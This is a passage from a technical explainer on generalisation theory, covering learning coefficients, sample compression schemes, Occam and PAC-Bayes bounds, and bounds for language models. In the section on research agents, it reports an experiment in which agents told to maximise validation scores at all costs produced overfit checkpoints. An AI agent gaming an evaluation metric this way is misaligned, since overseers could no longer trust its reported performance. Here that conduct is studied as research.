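A model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, shows the effect. If the excess loss near the best setting is $a^2+b^2$, the settings within tolerance $\varepsilon$ form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=1$, which is the regular value $k/2$. If the excess loss is $a^2$, then $b$ has no effect and the settings form a strip with area proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=1/2$. With a million examples, the main term is about 20 bits in the first case and 10 in the second.

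Parameters can also be partly redundant. If the excess loss is $a^2b^2$, each parameter affects the loss unless the other is 0. The learning coefficient is again 1/2, but now $\mu=2$, which reduces the description length slightly further. Unlike $k/2$, the learning coefficient depends on the distribution the model is learning, so the same network can be less complex on one task than on another. Watanabe also showed that the leading term of the generalisation error in Bayesian learning is $\lambda/m$.

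Urdshals and colleagues use a less formal argument to connect $\lambda$ with quantisation, the practice of storing each weight with fewer bits. Near a trained network with $k$ weights, they predict that keeping the increase in loss below $\varepsilon$ takes about

$$\frac\lambda k\log_2\frac1\varepsilon$$

bits per weight. The argument compares the volume of a rounding cell with the volume of the low-loss region, but a cell can have a small enough volume and still have the wrong shape. When the excess loss is $a^2$, the formula gives the correct total for a code that spends every bit on $a$. Quantisation with equal precision for both parameters needs about twice that total.

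They tested the prediction on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, using checkpoints saved throughout training. For each checkpoint, they reduced the number of values a weight could take until the loss had risen by 0.5. They estimated the local learning coefficient separately by sampling weights near the trained ones and measuring how much the loss rose on average. Checkpoints with higher estimates needed finer quantisation. Over a large part of training, the relationship was close to linear, with $R^2=0.98$ for the models in their main comparison.

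Both quantities rose during training, so a shared trend could account for some of this agreement. A loss increase of 0.5 is also much larger than the small tolerances the theory assumes, although other tolerances gave similar results. The estimates of the learning coefficient depend on the sampling procedure's settings, and Urdshals and colleagues think the estimates probably differ from the true values, which are unknown for large transformers.

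## Classes with small VC dimension but no short description

A class with a small VC dimension can be learned from few examples, but its functions need not have the short descriptions that MDL favours. One of the simplest classes in learning theory can be learned from a few hundred examples, yet it contains functions that take many bits to write down.

### Thresholds on a line

Let the inputs be the whole numbers from 1 to $M$. For each $k$ from 1 to $M+1$, let $f_k(x)$ be 1 when $x\ge k$ and 0 otherwise. This class has VC dimension 1 for every $M$, but its capacity is $\log_2(M+1)$ bits, which is just over 64 bits when $M=2^{64}$. By Kraft's inequality, every prefix code for the class gives at least one function a codeword at least as long as the capacity. No finite number of bits is enough to encode every threshold function on the real line.

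The number of examples a learner needs does not depend on $M$. Suppose the learner puts its threshold at the smallest input labeled 1 in the training set, or at $M+1$ if there is none. It errs only on inputs between the true threshold and its own. Let $R$ be the shortest run of inputs that starts at the true threshold and has probability at least $\varepsilon$. If any training example falls in $R$, the learner's true error is below $\varepsilon$. The probability that all $m$ examples miss $R$ is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, so 300 examples are enough for a true error of at most 1% with 95% confidence. The finite-class bound requires about 4,740 when $M=2^{64}$, and it gives no guarantee on the real line.

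Rounding the threshold does not shorten the description if the distribution is unknown. Suppose a list of thresholds omits $f_k$, for some $k$ between 2 and $M$, and the inputs $k-1$ and $k$ each have probability one half. The function $f_k$ labels $k-1$ as 0 and $k$ as 1, but every threshold on the list gives both inputs the same label and so errs half the time. A list that works for every distribution must therefore contain almost the whole class. If the distribution is known, a list of order $1/\varepsilon$ thresholds is enough.

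### Bounds based on information

A learner's output may contain less information about the sample than the output's length suggests. In *Learners that Use Little Information*, Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017) measure this information by the mutual information between the sample and the learned function, which is at most the entropy of the output. If the mutual information is $I$ bits and the sample has $m$ examples, the generalisation gap exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability at most of order $I/(m\varepsilon^2)$.

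For thresholds, a suitable learner can make $I$ much smaller than 64 bits. The thresholds that fit the sample form a run of consecutive whole numbers, which always includes the true threshold $k$. The learner chooses the number in this run that is divisible by the highest power of 2. From the run 21 to 27, for example, it chooses 24.

For a fixed $k$, this learner has at most one possible output for each power of 2. If it outputs an odd multiple of $2^j$, the run contains no multiple of $2^{j+1}$. The run therefore lies between the two multiples of $2^{j+1}$ on either side of $k$, and the output is their midpoint. With $M=2^{64}$ there are 65 possible outputs, so the learner's output carries at most $\log_2 65\approx6$ bits. A union bound over these 65 functions reduces the sample size to about 720.

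The number of bits still grows with $M$, roughly as $\log_2\log_2M$, and Bassily and colleagues prove that some growth is unavoidable under two conditions. The learner must be proper, meaning that it always outputs a threshold, and consistent, meaning that it makes no training errors. For every such learner, randomised or not, there is a distribution labelled by a threshold on which it reveals at least a constant times

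$$\frac{\log\log M}{m^2}\ \text{bits}.$$

*A Direct Sum Result for the Information Complexity of Learning* (2018) removes the factor $1/m^2$, using the fact that ignoring the order of its examples never makes a learner reveal more. The learner that prefers high powers of 2 is therefore optimal up to a constant factor. On an infinite domain, no proper and consistent learner can keep the information below a fixed limit for every distribution. Bassily and colleagues left open whether other learners could. They also showed that if the learner knows the distribution of inputs, order $d\log m$ bits are enough for any class of VC dimension $d$, regardless of domain size.

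Capacity and VC dimension together don't determine how much information a learner's output must contain about its sample. The functions that are 1 on exactly one of $M$ inputs have a capacity of $\log_2M$ bits and VC dimension 1, much like thresholds. Bassily and colleagues show that for this class, if a learner picks at random among the functions that fit the sample, its output contains at most 2 bits of information about the sample.

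In 2020, Roi Livni and Shay Moran proved a related limitation of PAC-Bayes bounds that does not require the learner to be proper or consistent. For any threshold learner, sample size and prior, if $M$ is large enough, there is a distribution labelled by a threshold on which, with at least a constant probability, either the learner's true error is close to one half or the divergence between its posterior and the prior exceeds any value chosen in advance. PAC-Bayes analysis therefore cannot prove that thresholds on the real line are learnable, although a direct proof takes a few lines.

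These are worst-case results, and the growth they prove is very slow. Livni and Moran's lower bound depends on the iterated logarithm of $M$, which is the number of times one must take the logarithm to reach 1. For $M=2^{65{,}536}$, the iterated logarithm is only 5. The results do not rule out useful information-based bounds for thresholds stored in 64 bits or for distributions that occur in practice.

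### Sample compression schemes

Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth proposed a different kind of description in 1986, called a sample compression scheme. A compressor takes a labelled sample that some function in the class fits perfectly and keeps at most $k$ of the examples. A reconstructor must then use only those examples to produce a function that labels the whole sample correctly. Some schemes also let the compressor send a few extra bits.

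Thresholds have a scheme of size 1. The compressor keeps the smallest input with the label 1, and the reconstructor puts the threshold there. If the compressor keeps nothing, the reconstructor outputs the function that is always 0. Rectangles in the plane have a scheme of size 4, which *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes. The compressor keeps a positive example for each side of the smallest rectangle around the positive examples, and the reconstructor rebuilds that rectangle.

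Someone who already has the $m$ inputs can identify the retained examples by their positions in the list. There are at most $(em/k)^k$ ways to choose up to $k$ positions, so naming them takes at most $k\log_2(em/k)$ bits, or roughly $k\log_2 m$ when $k$ is small. The labels of the retained examples add at most $k$ bits. With 1,000 examples, describing a threshold takes about 10 bits, even if the threshold is a real number with infinitely many digits.

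This description leads to a generalisation bound because the reconstructed function depends only on the retained examples. Fix a choice of positions before looking at the data. The examples at the other positions, of which there are at least $m-k$, are then fresh test data for the reconstructed function. The finite-class bound for learners with no training errors then applies, with choices of positions counted instead of functions. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

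$$\mathrm{err}(h)\le\frac{k\ln(em/k)+\ln(1/\delta)}{m-k}.$$

Sending $b$ extra bits multiplies the number of choices by $2^b$ and adds $b\ln2$ to the numerator.

The table compares the arguments as applied to thresholds. It gives the approximate number of examples enough to guarantee a true error of at most 1% with 95% confidence, using the exact number of choices in each case.

| Argument | $M=1{,}000$ | $M=2^{64}$ | Real line |
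|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Count all thresholds | 990 | 4,740 | no guarantee |
| Count outputs of the powers-of-2 learner | 530 | 720 | no guarantee |
| Count choices of retained example | 990 | 990 | 990 |
| Direct argument | 300 | 300 | 300 |

The direct argument avoids the factor $\ln m$ in the compression bound. Cai and colleagues note that this factor can also be removed for every stable compression scheme. A scheme is stable if deleting examples that the compressor did not keep leaves the reconstructed function unchanged, as is the case for the threshold scheme.

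Cai and colleagues point out that bounds based on a fixed binary code are the special case of sample compression in which the compressor keeps no examples and sends only extra bits. One retained example can specify any of infinitely many thresholds, which no fixed number of bits can do. A scheme of constant size can reveal more than a constant amount of information because the retained example may itself take many bits to write.

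### From learnability to compression

A class with a compression scheme of bounded size is learnable, so its VC dimension is finite. Littlestone and Warmuth asked whether, conversely, every class of finite VC dimension $d$ has a scheme whose size depends only on $d$. Sally Floyd and Warmuth conjectured in 1995 that a size of order $d$ is enough.

The Sauer–Shelah lemma gives a code of $d\log_2(em/d)$ bits for the labels, but the decoder needs every input, so no examples remain for fresh test data. A compression scheme has to work without the discarded inputs, so the lemma doesn't settle the question.

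Early schemes based on boosting, which combines many weak predictors into a vote, kept order $d\log m$ examples. Moran and Yehudayoff, in *Proper PAC learning is compressing*, removed the dependence on $m$ with a scheme of size $2^{O(d)}$. Their reconstructor also takes a vote. Von Neumann's minimax theorem gives a probability distribution over functions such that, at each sample point, a randomly drawn function is probably correct. A short list drawn from this distribution then has a majority vote that is correct at every sample point, and the compressor keeps the examples needed to rebuild the functions on the list. The length of the list depends on the dual VC dimension (the VC dimension with functions and inputs swapped), which can be exponential in $d$.

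In November 2026, Cai and colleagues reduced the size for every class to $O(d^2\log^2d)$ examples and $O(d\log^2d)$ extra bits. Their scheme avoids the dual dimension by sending the candidates for the vote indirectly:

1. The compressor and reconstructor agree in advance on an order for all the functions in the class.
2. The compressor selects a set $W$ of sample inputs. For each labelling of $W$ that the class can produce, the reconstructor takes the first function in the order with that labelling. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, this gives at most $(|W|+1)^d$ candidates, and the reconstructor can find them without knowing the correct labels.
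3. The compressor repeatedly finds the sample point where the weighted vote of the candidates is most wrong, records that labelled example, and reduces the weight of the candidates that mislabel it. After order $d\log d$ rounds, a vote using the average weights is correct on the whole sample. The reconstructor repeats the same updates from the recorded examples.

The hard part is choosing $W$ so that some mixture of the candidates has error at most 1/4 at every sample point. The proof starts with all the probability on a function that fits the sample. It moves probability towards functions earlier in the order, as far as a small error allowance at each point permits. It then adds inputs to $W$, which splits the class into smaller cells of functions that agree on $W$. Each round either produces a suitable set of candidates or raises the entropy of the cells' probabilities by more than 1/128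 of a bit. This entropy starts at zero and cannot exceed $d\log_2(|W|+1)$, so the process ends after order $d\log d$ rounds. Each round before the last adds order $d\log d$ inputs, and the last may add order $d^2\log^2d$.

An AI system called Cogentic, running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, found the proof without hints, at a cost of about \$344. Its first scheme had size about $d^{16}$, and it then reduced the size in several steps. Cai and colleagues simplified the final proof.

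The theorem describes how the number of retained examples grows with $d$ and is not a practical method of compression. For $d=1$, the explicit constants in the proof allow more than two billion retained examples, although thresholds need only one. The theorem implies sample sizes of order $d^2/\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors, whereas the best learners need only order $d/\varepsilon$.

### The linear conjecture

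Floyd and Warmuth's conjecture is still open. Cai and colleagues do not resolve it, and Chernikov (2026) describes it as open in *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes*. Some classes need at least $d$ retained examples, and nobody has found a class that needs more if the scheme keeps the examples' labels. Chernikov constructs schemes of size $2^{O(d)}$ whose output always belongs to the original class, which a majority vote does not guarantee. It is not known whether such schemes can have polynomial size.

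In March 2026, Benchong Li announced a resolution of the conjecture. The April version, retitled *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (Liu and Li, 2026), no longer makes this claim. It assigns each function in a finite class a set of $d$ labelled points so that, of any two functions, at least one does not fit the other's set. This would not give a compression scheme, because a sample may not contain the assigned points. Applying the method only to the sample's inputs does not help either, because the reconstructor does not receive the full list of those inputs.

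The proof of the weaker result also has a gap, though the theorem itself may still be true. The proof assumes that some set of $d$ labelled points always fits exactly one of the remaining functions. A known counterexample, due to Warmuth, consists of the ten strings obtained by rotating 11000 and 11010, treated as functions on five points. All four patterns occur on every pair of positions, but no three positions have all eight, so $d=2$. Every pattern on every pair occurs in at least two strings, so the procedure can't take its first step.

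Specialists have not treated the March announcement as a solution. In April, Bourneuf, Hodor and colleagues (2026) called the conjecture "wide open" in *Sample Compression Schemes for Balls in Structurally Sparse Graphs*, and neither of the November papers cites Li's work. Chase (2022) had earlier announced a scheme of size $d$ in *Optimally compressing VC classes*, but replaced the paper with an empty file a day later. *A Labelled Sample Compression Scheme of Size at Most Quadratic in the VC Dimension* (2022) announced a quadratic bound, but Cai and colleagues do not cite it and call their own result the first improvement on the exponential bound.

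### The sample as a codebook

Learnability from few examples therefore does not guarantee short descriptions in a code fixed before seeing the data, but it does guarantee them in a code that can refer to the training examples. For example, a threshold neuron with 1,000 real-valued inputs has infinite capacity, but some compression schemes for such neurons keep a number of examples proportional to the number of inputs. If a scheme keeps 1,001 out of a million examples, specifying which ones takes about 11,400 bits. Those bits cannot be decoded without the examples, so they do not measure the size of a self-contained description of the neuron.

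## Generalisation bounds from the description length of one trained network

The finite-class bound depends on the capacity of the whole class, so it gives the same guarantee for a function that takes one line to describe as for one that takes a million bits. We can improve on this by choosing a code for the functions before seeing the data. The guarantee then depends on the length of the codeword for the function that training produced.

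### The Occam bound

The finite-class proof divides the failure probability $\delta$ equally among the functions in $H$. The Occam bound instead gives each function $h$ the share $\delta2^{-L(h)}$, where $L(h)$ is the length in bits of the codeword for $h$ in a prefix code chosen before seeing the data. By Kraft's inequality, these shares add up to at most $\delta$.

Hoeffding's inequality for deviations in one direction says that the true error of $h$ exceeds its training error by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to the share of $h$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function with a codeword satisfies

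$$\mathrm{err}(h)\le\mathrm{err}_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth proved a result of this kind in *Occam's Razor* (1987) for learners that make no training errors. The true error is then at most $(L(h)\ln2+\ln(1/\delta))/m$.

If all codewords have the same length, that length is $\log_2|H|$, rounded up, and the bound reduces to the finite-class bound, with $\ln(1/\delta)$ instead of $\ln(2/\delta)$ because it covers only one direction. Unequal lengths tighten the bound for some functions and loosen it for others. With a million examples, a capacity of 10,000 bits limits the gap to 5.9 percentage points for every function in the class. The limit is 1.9 points for a function with a 1,000-bit codeword, but at most one function in $2^{9{,}000}$ can have a codeword that short.

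The code must not depend on the sample. Otherwise one could give the codeword 0 to whichever function training chose. In the birthday problem with a sample of 1,000 students, the formula would then bound the true error at 4.3%, although the expected error is at least 25%. The union bound fails here because the function with the short codeword changes from sample to sample. The code can depend on other data, as long as they are independent of the sample.

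### PAC-Bayes bounds

Naming one exact function can waste bits when many similar functions would do equally well. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by replacing the code length with the divergence of the posterior distribution $Q$ over functions from the prior $P$. *Bound to Disagree* gives a standard version, due to David McAllester and Andreas Maurer. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

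$$\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\,\mathrm{err}(h)\le\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\,\mathrm{err}_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt m/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The proof replaces the union bound with an inequality that holds for any function $\varphi$ and any two distributions:

$$\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\,\varphi(h)\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\mathbb E_{h\sim P}\,e^{\varphi(h)}.$$

Let $\varphi(h)$ be $m$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between coins with biases $\mathrm{err}_S(h)$ and $\mathrm{err}(h)$, in that order. For any $h$ fixed in advance, the average of $e^{\varphi(h)}$ over samples is at most $2\sqrt m$. Since $P$ does not depend on the sample, the same bound holds when we also average over $h$ drawn from $P$. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over samples, the average of $e^{\varphi(h)}$ over $P$ is at most $2\sqrt m/\delta$. The divergence between the coins is at least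 twice the squared difference between their biases, which gives the square root.

If $Q$ puts all its probability on one function $h$ and $P(h)=2^{-L(h)}$, the divergence is $L(h)\ln2$. The bound is then the Occam bound with an extra term, $\ln(2\sqrt m)$, which for a million examples is equivalent to adding 11 bits to $L(h)$.

A more spread-out posterior gives a shorter description. Suppose a weight has 32 bits, the prior is uniform over its $2^{32}$ values, and the posterior is uniform over $2^{29}$ of them that work equally well. The divergence is $\ln 8$ nats, or 3 bits, although writing down any particular value takes 32 bits. The "bits-back" argument accounts for the other 29. The sender can use 29 bits of an unrelated message to pick the value. Once the receiver has decoded the labels, it can repeat the training, find the same $2^{29}$ values, and recover those 29 bits from the value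 that the sender picked.

However, the guarantee applies to the average error of a network that draws new weights from $Q$ for each prediction, and not directly to the error of any single network.

### Information about the sample

The best prior in hindsight is the distribution of the learner's output, averaged over all the samples it might have received. *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021) notes that the expected divergence from this prior is the mutual information $I$ between the sample and the output. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, bound the expected gap directly in terms of this quantity. For classification error, with $I$ in bits,

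$$\big|\mathbb E[\mathrm{err}(h)-\mathrm{err}_S(h)]\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{I\ln2}{2m}}.$$

The inequality used for PAC-Bayes proves this too. We apply it to $\lambda$ times the gap, comparing the actual pairs of sample and function with pairs in which the function comes from an independent sample. For independent pairs, the logarithm on the right is at most $\lambda^2/(8m)$ by Hoeffding's argument. Dividing by $\lambda$ and choosing the best $\lambda$ gives the square root. The result bounds the average gap over samples, so a particular sample can have a larger gap.

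The bound depends on whether $I$ measures information in the weights or in the function. With real-valued weights and deterministic training, the information in the weights can be infinite. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) points out that weights may contain information about the training data that the network does not use in its predictions, so it derives bounds from the predictions.

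On a finite input domain, the information in the function cannot exceed the capacity $C$. The function $f$ that training produces has at most $2^C$ possible values, so

$$I(S;f)\le\mathrm{entropy}(f)\le\log_2|H|=C.$$

For the threshold network $A(20,100,1)$ with real-valued weights, Cover's sum limits $C$ to about 35,500 bits. The expected gap with a million examples is therefore at most 11 percentage points, even if the digits of the weights encode the entire training set. If a learner tends to produce the same few functions, its output contains less than $C$ bits of information about the sample, and if it ignores the sample, its output contains none. However, if a learner must output a threshold on a line that fits the sample, no fixed limit on this information holds for every distribution.

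Measuring $I$ directly would require the distribution of trained networks over many samples, but in practice a code provides an upper bound. In their paper on prequential regret, Yang and colleagues extend the chain by noting that the entropy of a network's function is at most that of its stored weights, which is at most the weights' expected code length.

### From a compressed file to a guarantee

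To compute a bound for a trained network, one compresses the network, counts the bits and inserts the number into the formula:

1. Before seeing the data, fix a decoder, which includes the architecture, any random seed and the decompression program.
2. Train a network and compress it into a file that the decoder can read.
3. Measure the training error of the decompressed network, which may be higher than that of the original.
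4. Insert this error and the length of the file into the Occam bound.

The description length must also include a few bits to mark the end of the file, plus the bits needed to record every choice made after seeing the data. Choosing the best of five rounding precisions, for example, adds 3 bits.

Ordinary compression is far from enough to give a useful bound. For a network with a million weights and 50,000 training examples, storing 4 bits per weight gives a bound of more than 500 percentage points. A bound below 50 percentage points requires a file smaller than 36,000 bits, or 0.036 bits per weight.

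Restricting training to a random subspace is one way to reach such sizes. The weights are $w_0+Az$. The seed determines the starting weights $w_0$ and the matrix $A$, and training adjusts only a short vector $z$. The file then needs to contain only the rounded $z$.

In the 2017 paper that found path-norm bounds vacuous, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy instead bounded the error of a network with randomised weights. They sorted the MNIST digits into two groups, trained networks to tell them apart, and then adjusted a Gaussian distribution over the weights to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound. For a network with about 470,000 weights, the Gaussian's divergence from the prior was about 5,100 nats, or 7,400 bits (a nat is $1/\ln2\approx1.44$ bits). The upper bound on the randomised network's error was 16.1%, and its measured error was 3.4%. They calculated the bound using the coin divergence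 from the proof. The looser square-root formula would have given about 24%.

Wenda Zhou and colleagues (2019) extended the approach to ImageNet with pruned and quantised networks, and Sanae Lotfi and colleagues (2022) used random subspaces. In 2024 Lotfi and colleagues combined subspaces with low-rank updates to obtain a bound for a language model the size of GPT-2.

| Work | Task | Guaranteed | Uniform guessing | Guarantee covers |
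|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy, 2017 | MNIST, two groups | 16.1% error | 50% | randomised network |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2019 | ImageNet | 96.5% error | 99.9% | compressed, randomised network |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 | CIFAR-10 | 58.2% error | 90% | compressed network |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | web text | 12.1 bits per token | 15.6 | compressed language model |

None of these guarantees covers the network that ordinary training would have produced.

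### Language models

The usual loss for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. This loss has no upper limit, which is one reason the proof is harder for language models. Lotfi and colleagues therefore mix the model's predictions with a small share $\alpha$ of uniform guessing, which limits the loss to $\ln(V/\alpha)$ for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens.

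The tokens in a document also depend on one another, so Lotfi and colleagues first treated whole documents as the independent examples. But a modern language model has hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. According to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), this approach therefore requires compressing the model by a factor of more than 100, which severely degrades its performance.

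Finzi and colleagues count tokens instead. For a model with $W$ parameters stored at $b$ bits each and $m$ training tokens, let $\rho=(bW\ln2)/m$, ignoring a tiny term for the failure probability. They prove that the expected loss exceeds the training loss of the original model by at most

$$\rho\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt\rho+\sqrt{2\rho}+\text{(increase in training loss from quantisation)},$$

where $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies around what the model itself expects. An earlier token-level bound had a leading term proportional to $\sqrt{\rho/2}$ instead of $\rho$. For $\rho=1/9$ and a loss range of 11 nats, this change lowers the leading term from 2.6 nats to 1.2.

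A compute-optimal model has the size and amount of training data that give the lowest loss for a fixed computing budget. The best ratio is about 20 training tokens per parameter. For such a model, with 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000, Finzi and colleagues estimate a bound of about 1.8 nats per token on the generalisation gap. The guarantee is informative because the bound plus the training loss of around 2 nats is well below the 10.8 nats of uniform guessing. It is still loose, since the bound is nearly as large as the training loss.

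The bound covers the quantised model with smoothed predictions. Its expected loss averages only over new next tokens that could have followed the contexts in the training text, not over new documents.

At a fixed number of bits per parameter, $\rho$ stays the same as compute-optimal models grow. Finzi and colleagues found that loss variation and quantisation error fall with model size, which tightens the bound somewhat. A larger improvement requires a code whose length grows more slowly than the number of parameters.

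*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, July 2026) introduced such a code. A prequential code sends the training data using the predictions of a partly trained model, so it needs bits for everything unpredictable in the data, whether or not the model learns from it. Requential coding sends different training data that take far fewer bits to describe.

The model to be encoded is called the student. At each step it generates numbered batches of text from a random seed that the sender and receiver share. The sender selects one batch using a teacher, which is typically a model of the same design that trains on real data. The selection rule ensures that the chosen batch has the same distribution as text from the teacher. The sender transmits only the batch's number, and the student trains on the batch. The receiver has an identical student, so it can regenerate the batch from the shared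 seed and repeat the training step without the teacher or any real text.

If $K_t$ is the divergence of the teacher from the student at step $t$, in bits, the expected length of the message is at most

$$K_t+2\log_2(1+K_t)+5.21.$$

When the two models agree, almost any batch works and the message takes only a few bits. With a divergence of 10 bits, the sender has to search about a thousand batches.

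This search would take far too long for the large batches used in training, but the bound requires only that the code exists. Qiu and colleagues compute the code's length by sampling directly from the teacher, which takes about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training. They also prove a limit on how far the actual length is likely to exceed the sum of these expected lengths.

For compute-optimal models, the code takes about 1 bit per parameter. At exactly 1 bit per parameter, with $\Sigma=0.1$ and 20 tokens per parameter, the formula of Finzi and colleagues gives a gap of at most about 0.66 nats per token. Four-bit quantisation would give about 2.1 nats even if it did not increase the loss. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, the requential bound was tighter than this idealised 4-bit bound and tightened further as models grew. For all but the smallest models, code length per parameter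 fell as a power of model size. If that trend continues, the bound on the gap approaches zero.

The guarantee covers the student with smoothed predictions, not the teacher that trained on real text. When Qiu and colleagues trained for several passes over 100 million tokens, training loss kept falling, but the code length grew fast enough that the best guarantee came after about one pass.

### Research agents

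A training method can have a short description even when the resulting weights do not. Bertran and colleagues' one-bit feedback experiment gave a guarantee for the agent's own models. In their second experiment, in June 2026, one agent searched for a good model using numerical validation scores. A separate model then summarised the agent's strategy in at most 32 tokens, and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the result from only the summary and the training data.

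The new models matched the originals to within 5%, or beat them, at 38 of 41 points where the first agent had reached a new best score. The finite-class bound applies if we count possible prompts instead of functions. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it limits the gap between validation error and true error to 19 percentage points with 5,000 validation examples and 6 percentage points with 50,000 examples. The bound covers the reproduced model, not the original. On five classification tasks, a sharper version of the one-bit bound gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points, and the observed differences between validation and held-out accuracy were at most 1.9 percentage points.

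Bertran and colleagues also tried to make agents overfit by giving them direct access to the validation examples and telling them to maximise the score at all costs. Of 102 checkpoints, 38 had a validation score more than 10% better than the held-out score. None of these 38 could be reproduced from a 128-token prompt, and neither could 6 of the other 64. The guarantees assume that the language model did not memorise the validation data during pretraining.

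### Judges with a few dozen bits of training

A pretrained model can be part of the decoder, so its billions of weights need not count towards the description length. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) used this to certify judges, which are models that classify the outputs of other models as safe or unsafe. They froze existing judges with up to 8 billion parameters and trained small adaptors, which modify the frozen weights.

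Their most compact adaptor has as few as one trainable number per layer. For a judge with 32 layers, these numbers take 64 bits when each is rounded to 2 bits, and a shared scale for converting them back to real values takes another 16. Marking the end of the file brings the total to 91 bits. For a description of this length, the Occam bound is about 20 percentage points above the training error with 792 examples, and 1 point above it with 300,567.

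These are the sizes of the smallest and largest datasets that Lamb and colleagues used. On the largest, BeaverTails, their upper bounds on the error rate ranged from 16.9% to 22.6%, depending on the judge. Most of each bound is measured error, because the description adds little. The standard adaptor, LoRA, took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits to describe on the same data, and its bounds were vacuous. However, the compact adaptor's test error was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than LoRA's.

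The guarantee covers a deployable model, the frozen judge with its rounded adaptor. It holds only if the frozen judge was not trained on the certification data, and only while the prompts and the model under supervision stay the same, so a new system prompt would need a new certificate.

### Certifying the original network

A guarantee for a compressed stand-in $g$ can be extended to the original network $f$ by measuring how often the two disagree. If $f$ is wrong on an input, then either $g$ is wrong too or the two give different labels. Hence

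$$\mathrm{err}(f)\le\mathrm{err}(g)+P\big(f(x)\ne g(x)\big).$$

Estimating the last term requires fresh inputs but no labels. *Bound to Disagree* applies this to a ResNet18 classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The stand-in was a network pretrained on half of the training data, plus an adaptor of about 30 bytes. Its error bound was 20.2%, and its test error was 15.0%. The original network's error bound was 35.1%, although its test error was only 5.8%. The original's bound is higher partly because the inequality counts every disagreement between the two networks as a mistake by the original, even when the original was right and the stand-in was wrong.

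Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, divide the input space into regions and bound the error using the number of examples in each, without compression or stand-ins. For one image classifier with a validation error of 20% on ImageNet, they guarantee an error of at most 30%. But *Bound to Disagree* found that one of their partition-based bounds gave a maximum error of 90.6% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing has an error of 90%.

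A held-out test set is usually a simpler way to certify a network. Ten thousand fresh labelled examples determine the error of any fixed network to within 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence, regardless of its description length. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) acknowledge that a test-set bound would be tighter than theirs, which depends on the number of internal features that a language model uses. Description-length bounds are useful when labels are too scarce to set aside, or for explaining why a network generalises.

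### Prequential regret as a predictor

A measure of description length can also predict which networks will generalise better even when it gives no useful guarantee. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed predicting generalisation from prequential regret, which is the number of extra bits that a prequential code needs to encode the labels compared with a code that uses the final network.

The theorem that the expected regret is at least the description length of the trained weights assumes that the trained network gives the correct training labels at least as much probability as someone could assign them knowing only the inputs and final weights. This assumption fails if the network underfits or if the weights almost reveal the labels.

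The second case may be common, because changing one label usually changes at least some digits of the weights. But even if the weights reveal the labels completely, the theorem's lower bound drops by at most the number of bits needed to encode the labels using the final network, which is close to zero for a near-perfect fit.

Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on 15,000-image subsets of CIFAR-10, varying depth, batch size and weight decay. Among networks with training accuracy above 85%, regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap, whether they measured the gap in loss or in error rate. An estimate of the mutual information between the data and the weights had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08. Of the 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, three that underfitted badly had negative regret, so their regret cannot be an upper bound on any description length.

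They also derive a bound on the number of errors in a test set of $n$ examples, but this bound is vacuous. To make the prior independent of how the $m+n$ examples are split, their description includes which $m$ formed the training set. The theorem can then rule out only events with probability below $\delta/\big(2\binom{m+n}{m}\big)$. If a network makes $n$ mistakes among all $m+n$ examples, a random split puts all of them in the test set with probability $1/\binom{m+n}{m}$, which is above that threshold. The bound therefore allows a test error of 100% with zero training error, however small the regret is.

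## Networks large enough to fit random labels

Bounds based on description length matter for large networks because bounds based on capacity are of little use for them. If an architecture can fit every labelling of its $m$ training inputs, its capacity on those inputs is $m$ bits, the maximum. A bound that depends only on the architecture's hypothesis class is then vacuous. Yet such networks, when trained on real data, often label new inputs well.

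This doesn't contradict any theorem, because an upper bound on the error can lie far above the actual error. But something other than the size of the class must explain why these networks generalize.

### The random-label experiments

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether ordinary image classifiers can fit random labels. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and then trained the same networks, with the same settings, on a copy of the data with every label replaced by a random class. Random labels have no relation to the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising.

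| Network | Weights (millions) | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small Inception | 1.65 | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1.74 | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 1.21 | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

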